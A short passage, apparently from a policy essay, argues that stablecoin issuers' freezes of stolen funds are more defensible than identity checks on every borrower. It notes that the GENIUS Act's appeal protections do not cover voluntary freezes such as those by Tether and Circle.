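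Freezes seem easier to defend than identity checks on every borrower. A freeze affects a limited number of addresses after a specific event, and the Binance case shows that it can save billions. Identity checks would burden every user, while the attackers of Drift and Binance had taken over somebody else's access. But freezes need better safeguards for people whose money an issuer blocks by mistake. The GENIUS Act requires lawful orders to freeze tokens to be open to review or appeal. That protection does not cover freezes that issuers make on their own initiative, as Tether and Circle appear to have done on 29 October.
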